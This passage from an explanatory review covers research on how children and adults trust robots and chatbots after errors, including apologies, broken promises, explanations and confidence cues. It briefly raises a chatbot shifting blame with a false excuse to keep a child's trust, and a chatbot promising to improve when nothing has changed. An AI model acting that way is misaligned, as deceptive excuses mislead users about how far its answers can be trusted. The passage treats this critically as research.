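From trial 5 on, the partner was always wrong, so every child who followed it accepted a wrong answer. If the robot's apology did make older children trust it for longer, it also made them accept more wrong answers. In the example above, children with the apologetic robot would accept on average about 1.8 of the last three wrong answers, compared with 0.9 for those with the apologetic woman.

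Some of this overreliance was reasonable. Before trial 6, the partner had been right four times out of five, so a sensible child could easily have given it another chance. Relying on it in trial 8, after three errors in a row, was harder to defend.

The excuse "Oops I made a mistake" became more misleading as the errors continued. The deceitful partner's reaction predicted what would happen next much better.

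If the partner had gone back to being right, the same apology might have stopped a sceptical seven-year-old from rejecting good answers because of one mistake. The game can't test this because it measures overreliance after the first error but not underreliance. If the partner were right on half of the later trials, researchers could see whether an apology helps children tell its right answers from its wrong ones or just makes them agree more often. The woman in Ronfard and Lane's four-round sticker game did go back to being right, but her apology made no reliable difference.

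Flanagan and colleagues give two reasons why machines might signal their errors as people do. Doing so could stop learners from giving up on a technology that occasionally fails, and it could remind learners who think machines know more than people that machines can be wrong too. Since the first effect would raise trust and the second would lower it, whether an apology helps depends on how much the child already trusted the machine and how often the machine is right.

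### What else is known about apologies to children

No other experiment appears to vary whether a robot apologises to children for a wrong answer. The robot in the experiment by Parreira and colleagues apologised after every failure, so the experiment had no unapologetic robot for comparison.

In *Can You Help Me?*, Flanagan and colleagues had a robot called Misty play a treasure-hunting game on a tablet with 100 children aged 6 to 10. Four times, the robot said that its camera had disconnected or that it didn't know which square to pick. It then told some children it would guess and asked others for help. On a scale from 0 to 3, trust averaged 2.72 when the robot asked for help and 2.43 when it didn't.

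These ratings covered things like honesty, and the robot's problems affected only its own half of the game, so the child never had to decide whether to believe it. The results may still be relevant to apologies, because some of the robots also described their feelings, for instance by saying that losing the camera made them "so scared". Children felt closer to such a robot when it asked for help (2.56) than when it only reported the feeling and guessed (2.06). An emotional statement may do little to make children feel closer to a machine that doesn't try to solve the problem, and the same might be true of "I'm so sorry" with no corrected answer.

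*‘Sorry’ Doesn’t Heal Children’s Hurt, But It Mends Relations*, from the University of Virginia, reports that a person's apology for a minor offence may not make a 6- or 7-year-old feel better, but does help to restore the relationship. A wrong answer is a different sort of offence. A child may think well of someone who apologises for one and still have no better reason to believe that person's next answer.

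### Adults in the same game

Flanagan and colleagues also had 168 American adults play the word-guessing game online, without an experimenter. The adults were slower to lose trust than the older children. After the first error, adults followed the partner 33 percentage points less often than before it, and 6- and 7-year-olds 45 points less often. The 4- and 5-year-olds didn't differ reliably from either group.

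The three reactions made no reliable difference to the adults. They recognised that the partner who said "ha ha" meant harm, yet 54% of those with the deceitful woman still chose her word on trial 7, compared with 64% for the apologetic robot.

Adults are probably not really so trusting. They may have expected a partner's accuracy to vary, as people's usually does, and so thought a correct answer was due. Some had their own ideas about the game, for example that it was "to test if we would still trust the robot". They also had little to lose by choosing a wrong name for an object they would never see again. Still, what restores adults' trust in a robot may not restore children's, since only the children acted on the difference between an accident and a trick.

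### Repairing adults' trust

Much more of the research on trust repair has studied adults than children. The University of Michigan article *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared robots' attempts to repair trust with no attempt. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

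Individual experiments can look more impressive, especially without a comparison group. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 adults worked with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks. Average trust was 76.5 out of 100 when the robot succeeded, but fell to 57.0 when it failed. The robot then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, and trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. In a second task, where the robot reported how many bricks were left, trust recovered 38% of the loss. Everyone saw the apology, so some of the recovery might have happened without it.

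The separate ratings are more informative than the total. In the brick-fetching task, ratings of how friendly and communicative the robot was fell to the mid-60s after the failure and rose to the high 70s after the apology. Ratings of its competence and consistency fell from the 70s to the low 50s and recovered only to the low 60s.

This is probably because an apology is itself communication. A robot that apologises shows that it notices failure and responds politely, which gives people direct evidence for rating it as communicative but no new evidence that it can deliver a brick. In the terms used for children's trust, an apology gives better grounds for social trust than for epistemic trust. A child might similarly decide that an apologetic chatbot is nice, but this ought to have no bearing on whether she believes what it says about volcanoes.

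Guo (2026), in *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, also found that different parts of trust recover differently. Adults built block structures with guidance from a person or a humanlike robot. The guide made a mistake, then apologised, explained and promised to do better. Trust in the robot returned to its starting level, and trust in the person almost did. The robot had started lower, however, and the person's mistake caused a sharper fall, so the robot's fuller recovery may not reflect a preference like the older children's for the apologetic robot. The adults also remained less willing to rely on the robot than on the person, and this gap was larger than the gaps in their other ratings.

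In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab and Richards (2025) asked adults to compare three kinds of chatbot apology: a bare "I'm sorry", one that acknowledged the user's feelings, and one that explained the error. People generally preferred the explanation, but they favoured the empathic apology when the chatbot had shown bias and had no clear preference when it had made something up. That last result is discouraging, because invented facts are among the errors a child is least likely to spot. The experiment measured which apology people liked, and an explanation they like might not make them better at judging the chatbot's next answer.

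### Admitting an error and putting it right

A robot can also try to fix its error. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 adults solved shape puzzles with a one-armed robot that sometimes froze, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. Afterwards the robot carried on as if nothing had happened, or it apologised and said vaguely that something might have gone wrong, or it apologised, named the error and, for misplaced and dropped pieces, fixed it.

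For those two errors, people trusted the robot more after either apology than when it continued without apologizing. Naming and fixing the error did not reliably raise trust more than the vague admission. When the robot froze for 15 seconds and then continued, its reaction made no reliable difference to trust, perhaps because people could see that the problem was over.

Acknowledging an obvious error may therefore provide much of the benefit, at least in people's ratings. But both acknowledgements included an apology, so the experiment can't separate the effect of saying sorry from that of noticing the mistake. Other results favour action. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe an experiment in which robots that corrected their own mistakes regained more trust than robots that waited for permission or did nothing. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), compensation was the most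 effective response by a robot that had repeatedly behaved badly towards its partner.

The natural equivalent for a chatbot is a corrected answer. But a corrected answer, unlike a puzzle piece in its proper place, may still be wrong, and a child who couldn't spot the first error may not spot the second.

### When a promise fails

A promise to do better can raise trust more than an explanation does, according to one experiment that Tabatabaei and colleagues summarise. In *Robot Broken Promise?*, Nesset, Romeo and colleagues (2023) showed adults a robot whose words repeatedly conflicted with its body language. But the adults trusted the robot significantly less when it had promised to improve and then failed again than when it had only given a general apology.

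This is partly because a promise raises expectations, so another error lowers them more. In a made-up example, a robot is right 95% of the time if its fault has been fixed and 40% if not. A listener who hears a promise thinks there is a 70% chance that the fault is fixed, and so expects the robot to be right 79% of the time. After another error, Bayes' rule lowers this to 49%, a fall of 30 points. A listener who hears only an apology, and thinks there is a 20% chance of a fix, goes from 51% to 41%, a fall of 10 points.

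The listener who heard the promise still ends up with the higher expectation, 49% against 41%. Higher expectations can therefore explain why trust falls further after a broken promise, but not why it would end up lower than after an apology. For that to happen, people must also doubt something else about the robot, most likely its honesty, because they have learned that its promises can't be trusted. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) studied this distinction between honesty and ability in *I Don't Believe You*, using a robot that broke a promise during a competitive game. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) summarise the result as showing that an apology can help when people attribute the failure to a lack of competence.

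When a chatbot says "I'll be more careful next time," the message is a promise, but usually nothing in the system has changed. Children who think that AI learns from every correction may be especially likely to believe this promise, though nobody seems to have tested this with them.

Repeated errors weaken the other strategies too. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes experiments with a simulated warehouse robot in which no strategy fully restored people's belief in the robot's ability or integrity after three failures. By then, apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and denials worked worst.

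### What happens after the apology

Webb and colleagues found that an explanation can take time to restore trust. In their firefighting computer game, a robot teammate refused to help 38 adults when they called it. It told half of them only that it was busy, and the other half that it had to help someone out of the building first. On a scale from 1 to 10, trust fell by a similar amount in both groups, from about 8 to between 4 and 5. By the end of the game, trust had recovered to 7.89 among those who had heard the reason, but only to 6.21 among the others.

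The robot refused to help rather than giving a wrong answer, and it had a good reason. It also came back and helped after 30 seconds, which supported its explanation. The apologetic partner in the word-guessing game never gave another right answer, so its later behaviour did not support its apology.

A machine can regain trust without saying anything. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), adults watched videos of a robot trying to pick up and put down objects, and bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. After a failure, seeing the robot succeed was enough to restore its perceived reliability, although it never apologised or explained.

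*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) treats people's trust in a delivery robot as either high or low and estimates the chance that it changes after each delivery. A successful delivery had a 21% chance of turning low trust into high trust. A failed delivery followed by a long explanation, including what the robot was doing to fix the problem, had a 10% chance, and no other message after a failure had a higher chance.

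Among people whose trust was still high, the most effective message after a failure was a denial, which put the blame on something other than the robot. Denials did worst in the warehouse experiments, but those experiments tested whether trust recovered after several failures. People who already trust a robot may believe its first denial much more readily than its third. Webb and colleagues also describe a navigation experiment in which blaming outside causes repaired trust better than admitting a failure of ability or integrity.

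Such an explanation is fine if it's true. The delivery study advises against denials that deceive or shift the blame when the robot is at fault. A chatbot that falsely told a child "the website I used was out of date" might keep her trust more easily than one that admitted it often gets such questions wrong, and she would have less reason to check its next answer.

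## When explanations lead to overreliance

Even a true explanation of why a machine makes errors can lead people to rely on the machine too much. So can an explanation of how it reached an answer, if people treat the explanation itself as a reason to believe the answer. Children have taken part in research on circular explanations, neatly presented wrong answers and confident speakers, but the evidence on explained errors, missing steps in a machine's reasoning, and explanations timed to a person's level of trust comes almost entirely from adults and older students.

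### Errors that feel understood

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army base, and decided with help from an automated aid whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased their trust and reliance, even when the aid didn't deserve it.

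This explanation helped when the aid was reliable, because it stopped people from rejecting good advice after a few errors. But it also removed the students' justified doubt when the aid was unreliable. Giving a reason for an error makes it seem limited to particular occasions, when it could otherwise mean anything, including that the machine is useless. But knowing that an aid fails on some slides helps only if you can tell which ones. Otherwise the explanation has much the same effect as the false excuses in the earlier Bayesian example, which kept a child expecting better answers than the source's record justified.

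A made-up example shows how much the machine's accuracy matters. Suppose an explanation leads people to accept 70% of a machine's answers instead of 50%, and they can't tell the right ones from the wrong ones. If the machine is right 90% of the time, then out of 100 answers they accept 18 more right ones and 2 more wrong ones. If it is right only 40% of the time, they accept 8 more right ones and 12 more wrong ones. Researchers who tested the explanation only with the accurate machine would conclude that it helped.

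No one appears to have run a version of the soldier experiment with children. A child could well react the same way to the older sister's remark that the chatbot guesses from patterns in text. The remark is true and ought to make the girl more careful, but it could also leave her feeling that she now understands the chatbot and has nothing to worry about.

Later studies have mostly tested whether explaining a machine's weaknesses in advance makes people more careful, with mixed results. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave some final-year high school students a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. These students and a control group then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. The students adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations,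 and reading the text did not reliably lower this figure.

A lesson for younger pupils had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) found that the lesson improved how middle-school pupils regulated their use of a chatbot in a science task. They argue that pupils need technical knowledge but also have to monitor and evaluate how they use the chatbot. That may be why a text about ChatGPT wasn't enough for the older students, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

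People can also overreact to a machine's weaknesses. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had 234 people critically examine an AI system's performance, as if debugging it, hoping they would then rely on it more appropriately. Instead, the participants relied on it less, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses so early. Reliance rose in the soldier experiment and fell in this one, but there is no sign in either that people became better at telling good advice from bad.

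### Circular answers from a voice assistant

Children seem to hold machines to a lower standard of explanation than people. In the experiments where 4- to 6-year-olds preferred a voice assistant's science answers to those of a child or a teacher, Haber and colleagues also varied the quality of the answers. For half of the children, the assistant always gave a real explanation and the person gave a circular one. For the other half, the roles were reversed. The real explanation for why lights turn on was that the circuit is complete and electricity flows to the light. The circular one was that the lights turn on because the switch is on, and that this gives us light.

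Afterwards, the experimenter asked whether each informant had been "very good or not very good" at explaining. In both experiments, children tended to say the assistant had been very good, even if all five of its explanations had been circular. They tended to say the same of the teacher if the teacher's explanations had been real, but were about evenly split if those explanations had been circular.

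The children paid some attention to the quality of the assistant's explanations. In the experiment with the teacher, more children sided with the assistant on most questions when it had given real explanations. They also judged it better than the teacher at answering science questions in that case, but had no preference even when the teacher had given real explanations and the assistant circular ones.

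Haber and colleagues suggest that children may treat a voice assistant as a tool for getting fast answers, and so may not examine what it says the way they would examine what a person says. Another possibility is that some children chose Alexa's answer because they liked Alexa, since the experimenter judged which explanation they accepted by asking whose answer they *liked*.

The experiments also don't measure overreliance as defined here, because the circular explanations weren't false. A child who accepts one learns nothing, but she doesn't come to believe anything untrue. The danger is greater if children are equally lenient when a machine explains its own error. "I got it wrong because I made a mistake" is as circular as the answer about the light switch. If a four-year-old finds it satisfying, she may stop wondering what went wrong and keep relying on the machine as before. Researchers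 could test this by having an assistant give some children a circular explanation of an error and others an informative explanation of the same error.

Explanations can also mislead adults with some training. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (2026), Teng, Tan and colleagues randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to see misleading AI explanations, correct ones or none. The misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, but the correct ones did not reliably make them more accurate than no explanation. Students who saw misleading explanations were also not reliably more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so feeling unsure could not help them spot their mistakes.

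### Numbered steps, dates and titles

Older children look for signs that an answer is right, but a wrong answer can have the same signs. Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, ran workshops for 26 middle-school girls in the United States. The girls saw screenshots of five questions and ChatGPT's answers. They wrote whether each answer was correct or incorrect, or that they were unsure, and explained why. Three of the answers were wrong, and the table shows how many girls judged them correct.

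| The question ChatGPT got wrong | What its answer included | Saturday event (14 girls) | After-school programme (12 girls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two five-digit numbers | The working | 36% | 67% |
| List papers on machine learning | Titles, authors and years | 58% | 50% |
| Add a line break to a comment in Google Docs | Four numbered steps | 79% | 67% |

Altogether, the girls judged these three answers correct 59% of the time. They had discussed how ChatGPT could be biased in an earlier activity, so a general warning about one kind of flaw had not made most of them suspicious of its facts.

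Their reasons were often about how the answers looked. One girl believed the Google Docs instructions because "it labels out the steps", and others pointed to the dates and to titles that matched the subject. Solyst and colleagues call this *aesthetic legitimacy*. A related reason, which they call *perceived transparency*, is that the answer appears to show how ChatGPT worked it out. One girl accepted the multiplication because ChatGPT "did the process of normal multiplication". The working shown may have had little to do with how ChatGPT arrived at its answer.

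Showing the working also helped some girls find the error. At the Saturday event, a few noticed something odd in the multiplication and redid it themselves, and others saw them checking and did the same. Most of that group rejected the answer. Hardly anyone in the after-school programme tried the multiplication, and two-thirds accepted the answer. Because the groups were so small and checking spread from girl to girl, one or two sceptical girls could account for much of the difference.

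Multiplication is therefore a special case, because the girls knew how to check it and only had to think of doing so. To check the other answers, they would have had to open Google Docs to try the instructions or search for the listed papers. It may be useful to ask whether an explanation gives a child something she can check with what she knows or has in front of her.

The workshops can't show how much the presentation mattered, because no girl saw the same wrong answers without the steps, dates or working. Some girls would probably have accepted the bare number, since they thought of ChatGPT as something like a calculator. One said she had "thought there was no chance it would get a math question wrong". Her view resembles the inherent and deductive models of AI described earlier, in which a computer has no obvious way of getting a sum wrong. Chatbots now rarely get multiplication wrong,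 but they still give steps and sources with their answers to harder questions, and some of those answers are wrong.

The girls also made excuses for the errors. One said the software might not have had the right information when the question was asked, and another said an answer might depend on how good the user's input was. These explanations could be true of some errors, but they don't explain why a chatbot would get a multiplication wrong. After learning that it had, one girl asked why anyone should trust it with medical questions. Solyst and colleagues describe the change as a shift from overtrust towards a more realistic view. They didn't measure which new answers the girls would accept, so some girls may just have become suspicious of every answer.

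Knowledgeable adults can also be persuaded by appearances. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams that included AI systems. On some questions, the humans agreed on an answer, saw answers and explanations from two of the systems, and then gave a final answer. The researchers measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI was right and whether the players would choose its answer.

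Whether an explanation showed an understanding of the question predicted the AI's correctness 76% of the time, and whether its reasoning was coherent predicted it 72% of the time. The players' choices followed more superficial features. The presence of quotations predicted their choices 70% of the time, and similarity to the question's wording predicted them 66% of the time.

Whether the explanation rested on evidence from the question was among the best predictors of both. Explanations that cited specific clues also helped the players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. So the girls had some reason to be impressed by details, which can be a good sign when the reader can trace them to something real. But these results are correlations, and an AI might cite better evidence on easier questions.

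The quiz players underrelied on the AI more often than they overrelied on it. They failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and gave up a correct answer for an incorrect AI answer in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right. Explanations don't inevitably lead to overreliance when people know the subject well and commit to an answer first.

### The missing step

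Some flaws in an explanation are harder to see than others, as in these three bad arguments that Mars has one moon. "Phobos and Deimos both orbit Mars, so it has one moon" contradicts itself. "Deimos broke up in 2011, leaving only Phobos" is a fabrication. "Phobos orbits Mars, so Mars has one moon" has a true premise but leaves out Deimos.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether adults notice these kinds of flaws in an AI's reasoning. They showed each of 800 people in the United States a picture, a short description of a social situation and an AI's step-by-step argument about whether someone had acted wrongly. The argument was sound, lacked an important step, contradicted itself or contained an invented detail. The researchers also varied whether its verdict matched the one most people had given. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an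 error, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and trusted the AI.

| Flaw in the reasoning | Reported an error when the verdict was correct | Reported an error when the verdict was incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

The first row shows that people sometimes report an error in sound reasoning because they dislike its conclusion. Subtracting these false alarms better estimates how many people noticed the flaw itself. For a missing step, the difference is 27 percentage points with a correct verdict and 21 with an incorrect one. For contradictions and invented details, it is between 47 and 55 points, roughly twice as large.

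Park and colleagues then counted the people who missed a flaw and rated their agreement or trust at 5 or more. When the flaw was a missing step, 42% of people did this if the verdict was correct and 35% if it was incorrect. For contradictions and invented details, the share was between 9% and 14%. The researchers also report overall figures of 27.5% for missing steps and 14.5% and 13.0% for the other two flaws. These don't match the first set of numbers, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but missing steps have the highest rate in both.

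Agreement with the verdict correlated strongly with trust in the AI (.82). Many people seem to have read the verdict, decided whether they agreed, and judged the reasoning accordingly. A child who asks a chatbot something she doesn't know can't do even this, because she has no answer of her own to compare with the chatbot's.

Moral judgements are an unusual test, since the "correct" verdict was only the majority's. Some participants may also have noticed that a step was missing but thought it too obvious to mention. A missing fact is more clearly an error in a factual question, such as one about the moons of Mars, but people can only notice the omission if they already know the fact. This is some reason to expect children to do worse than adults, though the experiment included no children.

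When the researchers asked a language model the same question they had asked the participants, whether a piece of reasoning contained a factual or logical error, it caught only 31% of the missing steps. When they defined the three kinds of flaw for it, it caught 79%, with no more false alarms. Asking a child "Is there anything it left out?" might therefore be more useful than asking "Is it right?", although this result comes from a language model and may not apply to a nine-year-old.

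An explanation of an error can also be incomplete. If a chatbot tells the girl that it counted Phobos and forgot Deimos, it has described the error but given her no reason to think it won't forget something else. She needs that reason, but may not notice that it's missing.

### Sounding sure and sounding unsure

Park and colleagues also wrote each argument in three tones by adding words like "definitely", "probably" or "perhaps", while keeping the content and any flaws the same. When the reasoning was flawed and the verdict was incorrect, 52% of people reported an error if the tone was confident, compared with 62% if it was neutral. When the reasoning was flawed but the verdict was correct, the figures were 31% and 38%. Ratings of trust barely changed, so a survey that measured only trust would have missed the effect. Hesitant wording did no better than neutral wording, which suggests that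 removing "definitely" is more useful than adding "perhaps".

Preschoolers also tend to believe a confident person until they catch that person making errors. They seem slower to use an informant's doubts. If 4-year-olds judge chatbots by past accuracy alone, as they seemed to judge people in Gelpí and colleagues' experiment, they will lose as much trust in a chatbot that says "I'm not sure" before a wrong answer as in one that sounds certain. The warning would then help only if it made the child check the answer at the time.

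Whether a warning helps depends on which answers the chatbot attaches it to. Suppose the chatbot from the earlier example, which gets 14 of 20 questions right, says "I'm not sure" about six answers, four of which are wrong. A child who rejects those six and accepts the rest accepts 2 of the 6 wrong answers, an overreliance of 33%, and rejects 2 of the 14 right ones, an underreliance of 14%. These rates match Child B's, even though she knows nothing about the subject. If the chatbot gives the six warnings at random, she does no better on average than Child C, who picked answers at random. If it adds "I could be wrong" to all 20 answers, the warning can't help her choose between them.

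The AI systems in the quiz tournament stated their confidence as a percentage, which was a poor guide to whether they were right. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one system reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other correctly answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. Gor and colleagues report that players who cited a confidence score as their reason for revising an answer were right 52.3% of the time, compared with 92.4% for players who relied on their own knowledge.

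### Explanations at the right moment

The best evidence that explanations can reduce errors of reliance, instead of adding to them, comes from experiments that fitted the explanation to how much the person already trusted the machine. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had adults with university degrees answer school science questions, and doctors diagnose patients from descriptions of their symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI assistant:

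1. The person chose an answer without help.
2. The AI gave its answer and a percentage for its confidence.
3. The person made a final choice.
4. The person learned the correct answer and rated how much they trusted the AI, from 0 to 10.

The trust ratings predicted what doctors did on the next problem. When the AI was wrong and had disagreed with the doctors, they switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When the AI was right, they rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

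In one experiment, the AI gave reasons for its answer only when a person's trust was 4 or lower. Compared with giving no reasons, this reduced underreliance at those moments by 13% to 31%, depending on the task, and made people's decisions 10% to 19% more accurate. The reasons supported the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gain came from persuading people when they were too reluctant to accept its answers.

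Giving reasons every time was less useful and sometimes harmful. It made the doctors' decisions less accurate and, in one version of the science task, increased underreliance among people whose trust was low. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect these people saw so many misleading explanations that they stopped believing any of them.

When trust was above 8, the AI instead gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. For example, it might tell a doctor that bronchitis was the likely diagnosis but that something else was possible. These reasons reduced overreliance at those moments by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy. Like the supporting reasons, they worked less well when the AI gave them every time. With an overconfident AI, people who always saw these reasons did worse at moments of high trust than people who never saw them.

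Expressing doubt can therefore prevent overreliance, even though hesitant words made little difference in the experiment on moral reasoning. One likely reason for the difference is that the AI gave people a specific alternative to think about, which a word like "perhaps" does not. Another is that the AI made them slow down. A forced 10-second pause before the final choice, with no explanation, also reduced overreliance when trust was high.

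It would be hard to give children the same benefit. The AI relied on trust ratings that the adults gave after every problem, and the researchers couldn't estimate trust accurately enough from behaviour alone. Children's ratings would be a doubtful substitute, because their ratings of robots have often stayed the same when their behaviour changed. The adults also learned the correct answer every time, so their trust could follow the AI's accuracy. A child who copies a chatbot's answer into her homework may not learn that it was wrong until a teacher marks it.

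The adults also had their own answer before they saw the AI's, and the researchers counted overreliance only when the two disagreed. A child usually asks a chatbot because she has no answer. The quiz players lost most of their caution when they had no answer or weren't confident in the one they had. They then adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of those cases.

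## Letting children find and investigate errors

Children can investigate a machine's mistakes themselves instead of being told why it was wrong. If the girl with the question about Mars had looked up its moons in a book first, she could have caught the chatbot's mistake herself. She could then have asked it again, or asked about Jupiter, to see what sort of mistakes it makes. Studies of several versions of this approach suggest that children who catch errors check more, at least for a few minutes, but there is much less evidence that catching errors helps with the ones they can't see.

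### Zebras with red and green stripes

The best controlled evidence comes from an experiment that didn't involve AI. In *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, Orticio, Meyer and Kidd (2024) tested 60 children aged 4 to 6 whom they met in parks around San Francisco Bay. Each child listened to 12 statements about animals in an e-book, each with a picture, and tapped a button to mark each statement right or wrong. Half the children heard only true statements. The other half heard four false ones, such as "Zebras have red and green stripes" with a picture of an ordinary zebra.

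The next chapter showed 20 aliens called zorpies on screen, all wearing dark glasses, and a recorded voice claimed that all zorpies have exactly three eyes. The child tapped a zorpie to take off its glasses, which always revealed three eyes, and then accepted the claim, rejected it or checked another zorpie.

Children who had heard only true statements checked 2.17 zorpies on average, and those who had heard some false ones checked 6.63. Some children in the second group raised its average by checking all or nearly all 20, and the researchers estimated the typical difference at only one zorpie. The effect was still reliable when they counted anyone who checked more than eight as having checked eight.

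In a second experiment, with 62 children aged 4 to 7, the share of false statements ranged from none to 80%. Each statement appeared as a separate search result with its own voice, so the children couldn't just decide that one speaker was unreliable. The more false statements they had heard, the more zorpies they checked, and older children adjusted more than younger ones.

The extra checking did not help these children, because the claim was true. But if two of the 20 zorpies had a different number of eyes, a child who checked two zorpies would have a 19% chance of finding an exception, and a child who checked seven would have a 59% chance. Orticio and colleagues ran simulations using the number of zorpies each child had checked. In these simulations, children who had heard false statements were more likely to expose a false claim, whether exceptions made up 10% or 40% of the zorpies.

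Hearing errors mostly made children careful about claims without making them dismissive. In the two experiments, 115 of the 122 children accepted the true claim in the end. However, of the 12 children who had heard 80% false statements, 3 rejected the claim even though every zorpie they had checked supported it. These 3 children may have stopped believing the pictures too.

Conditions were about as favourable as they could be, because the children knew what zebras look like, the pictures contradicted the false statements, and checking took one tap. Orticio and colleagues expect errors that children can't detect to have no effect on how much they check. They hadn't registered their analysis in advance. Judith Danovitch, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, points out in Scientific American's *Four-Year-Olds Respond to Misinformation by Exercising Instinctive Skepticism Muscles*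 that nobody yet knows whether the effects last or extend to other subjects.

### Easy puzzles that an AI got wrong

In *AI just keeps guessing*, Dangol, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wanted children to notice errors and investigate the reasons for them, whereas the zorpie experiment didn't ask children why the statements were wrong. The researchers built AI Puzzlers, a game that uses the same kind of coloured-grid puzzle as the research on children's mental models of AI. Children can spot a wrong grid much more easily than a wrong sentence in well-written text, even if they can't yet read fluently.

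The researchers tried the game with 21 children aged 6 to 11 in two 90-minute sessions at a summer camp. Working in small groups with adult facilitators, the children solved a puzzle, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o attempt it and explain its answer. In the second session, they also typed hints for the model.

The children expected the AI to do well. One group had just solved a puzzle they found easy, and all four children thought the AI would solve it too. "AI kind of knows everything," a six-year-old explained. When the wrong grid appeared, the group burst out laughing. In a separate pair, who had watched the AI fail nine times, one child predicted that it would be fast but wrong the tenth time, but the strange grid it produced still surprised them both.

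The children could also check the explanations. Hana, an eight-year-old (names are pseudonyms), pointed at the explanation and then at the grid, and said that one had "nothing to do with" the other. "It's like someone who is not listening," she added.

Errors in the text were harder to find. One explanation described a teal frame around a white centre, but also described the corners as white. Ten-year-old Finn thought the explanation was right and only the grid was wrong. Eleven-year-old Noa noticed that a teal frame can't have white corners.

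The children also had theories about the failures. After the AI's second attempt at one puzzle looked better than its first, Finn suggested that it was learning. His group predicted that the third attempt would be better still, but it was worse. "AI doesn't have the same mind as us," a nine-year-old said, and eight-year-old Leila called it "the internet's mind". Noa added that AI has only the information it's given, while people have other experiences to draw on.

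In another group, seven-year-old Juno kept pressing the button that asked for an answer. "Look, it changes every time," he said. Hana concluded that "AI just keeps guessing", and Juno concluded that it only "gets lucky".

Finn's theory is the best example of the approach. Many children believe that AI improves with every try, and his group tested a prediction based on that belief and saw it fail. Hana's theory is close to the older sister's remark that the chatbot guesses from patterns, but Hana had seen evidence for it herself. Her theory doesn't explain why some guesses are much better than others, though. "The internet's mind" is a weaker explanation of these errors, because the puzzles need no information beyond the examples on the screen.

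Children can learn a lot about how a machine fails by watching it, but still have no way of finding out why. Here, the software sent GPT-4o rows of numbers instead of the coloured grids, which may have made the patterns harder to find. The children could not see this conversion.

The failures also sometimes discouraged the children. One group kept rewriting its hint, adding the colours and the background, until a nine-year-old said, "I am so done with you, AI." Juno concluded that "AI is stupid", a belief that would be little help in judging a chatbot's answers about volcanoes.

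Dangol and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't measure, either before or after the sessions, which of an AI's answers the children would accept. The children were used to discussing technology with adult researchers, so other children might have said less. The facilitators' questions, such as what the AI could do to be smarter, may also have prompted some of the children's theories. The researchers say they didn't test whether the children would notice errors outside the game.

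### Lessons that expire

A child who concluded from AI Puzzlers that AI can't solve these puzzles would now be wrong. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI test, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in its *Results* at 98.5% in November 2026 on the original version, the kind of puzzle used in AI Puzzlers. The model scored 95.8% on a harder second version and 100% on a third, which uses unfamiliar game-like environments. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original version's hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%. On the third version, the slightly older GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

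This isn't true of every model. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored only 22.7% on the original version in October 2026. A child's belief about what "AI" can't do may therefore be right about one system and wrong about another they use the same day.

Such beliefs can make children too suspicious or too trusting. A child who remembers AI failing at puzzles may reject good answers to problems that look similar, and one who has learned to spot AI pictures by counting fingers will be fooled by those that show the right number.

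If a class played AI Puzzlers today with a model that gets 98.5% of the puzzles right, a child would see an average of one error in about 67 puzzles. She might reasonably decide that AI is always right, which is the belief the game was meant to correct. In the zorpie experiment, the children who had heard nothing false checked the least. As machines improve, children will see fewer mistakes obvious enough to learn from, and the remaining mistakes will probably be harder to spot.

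Ways of checking an answer should stay useful longer than lists of what AI gets wrong. The children in AI Puzzlers used the first three of these checks.

| The check | An error it can catch | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
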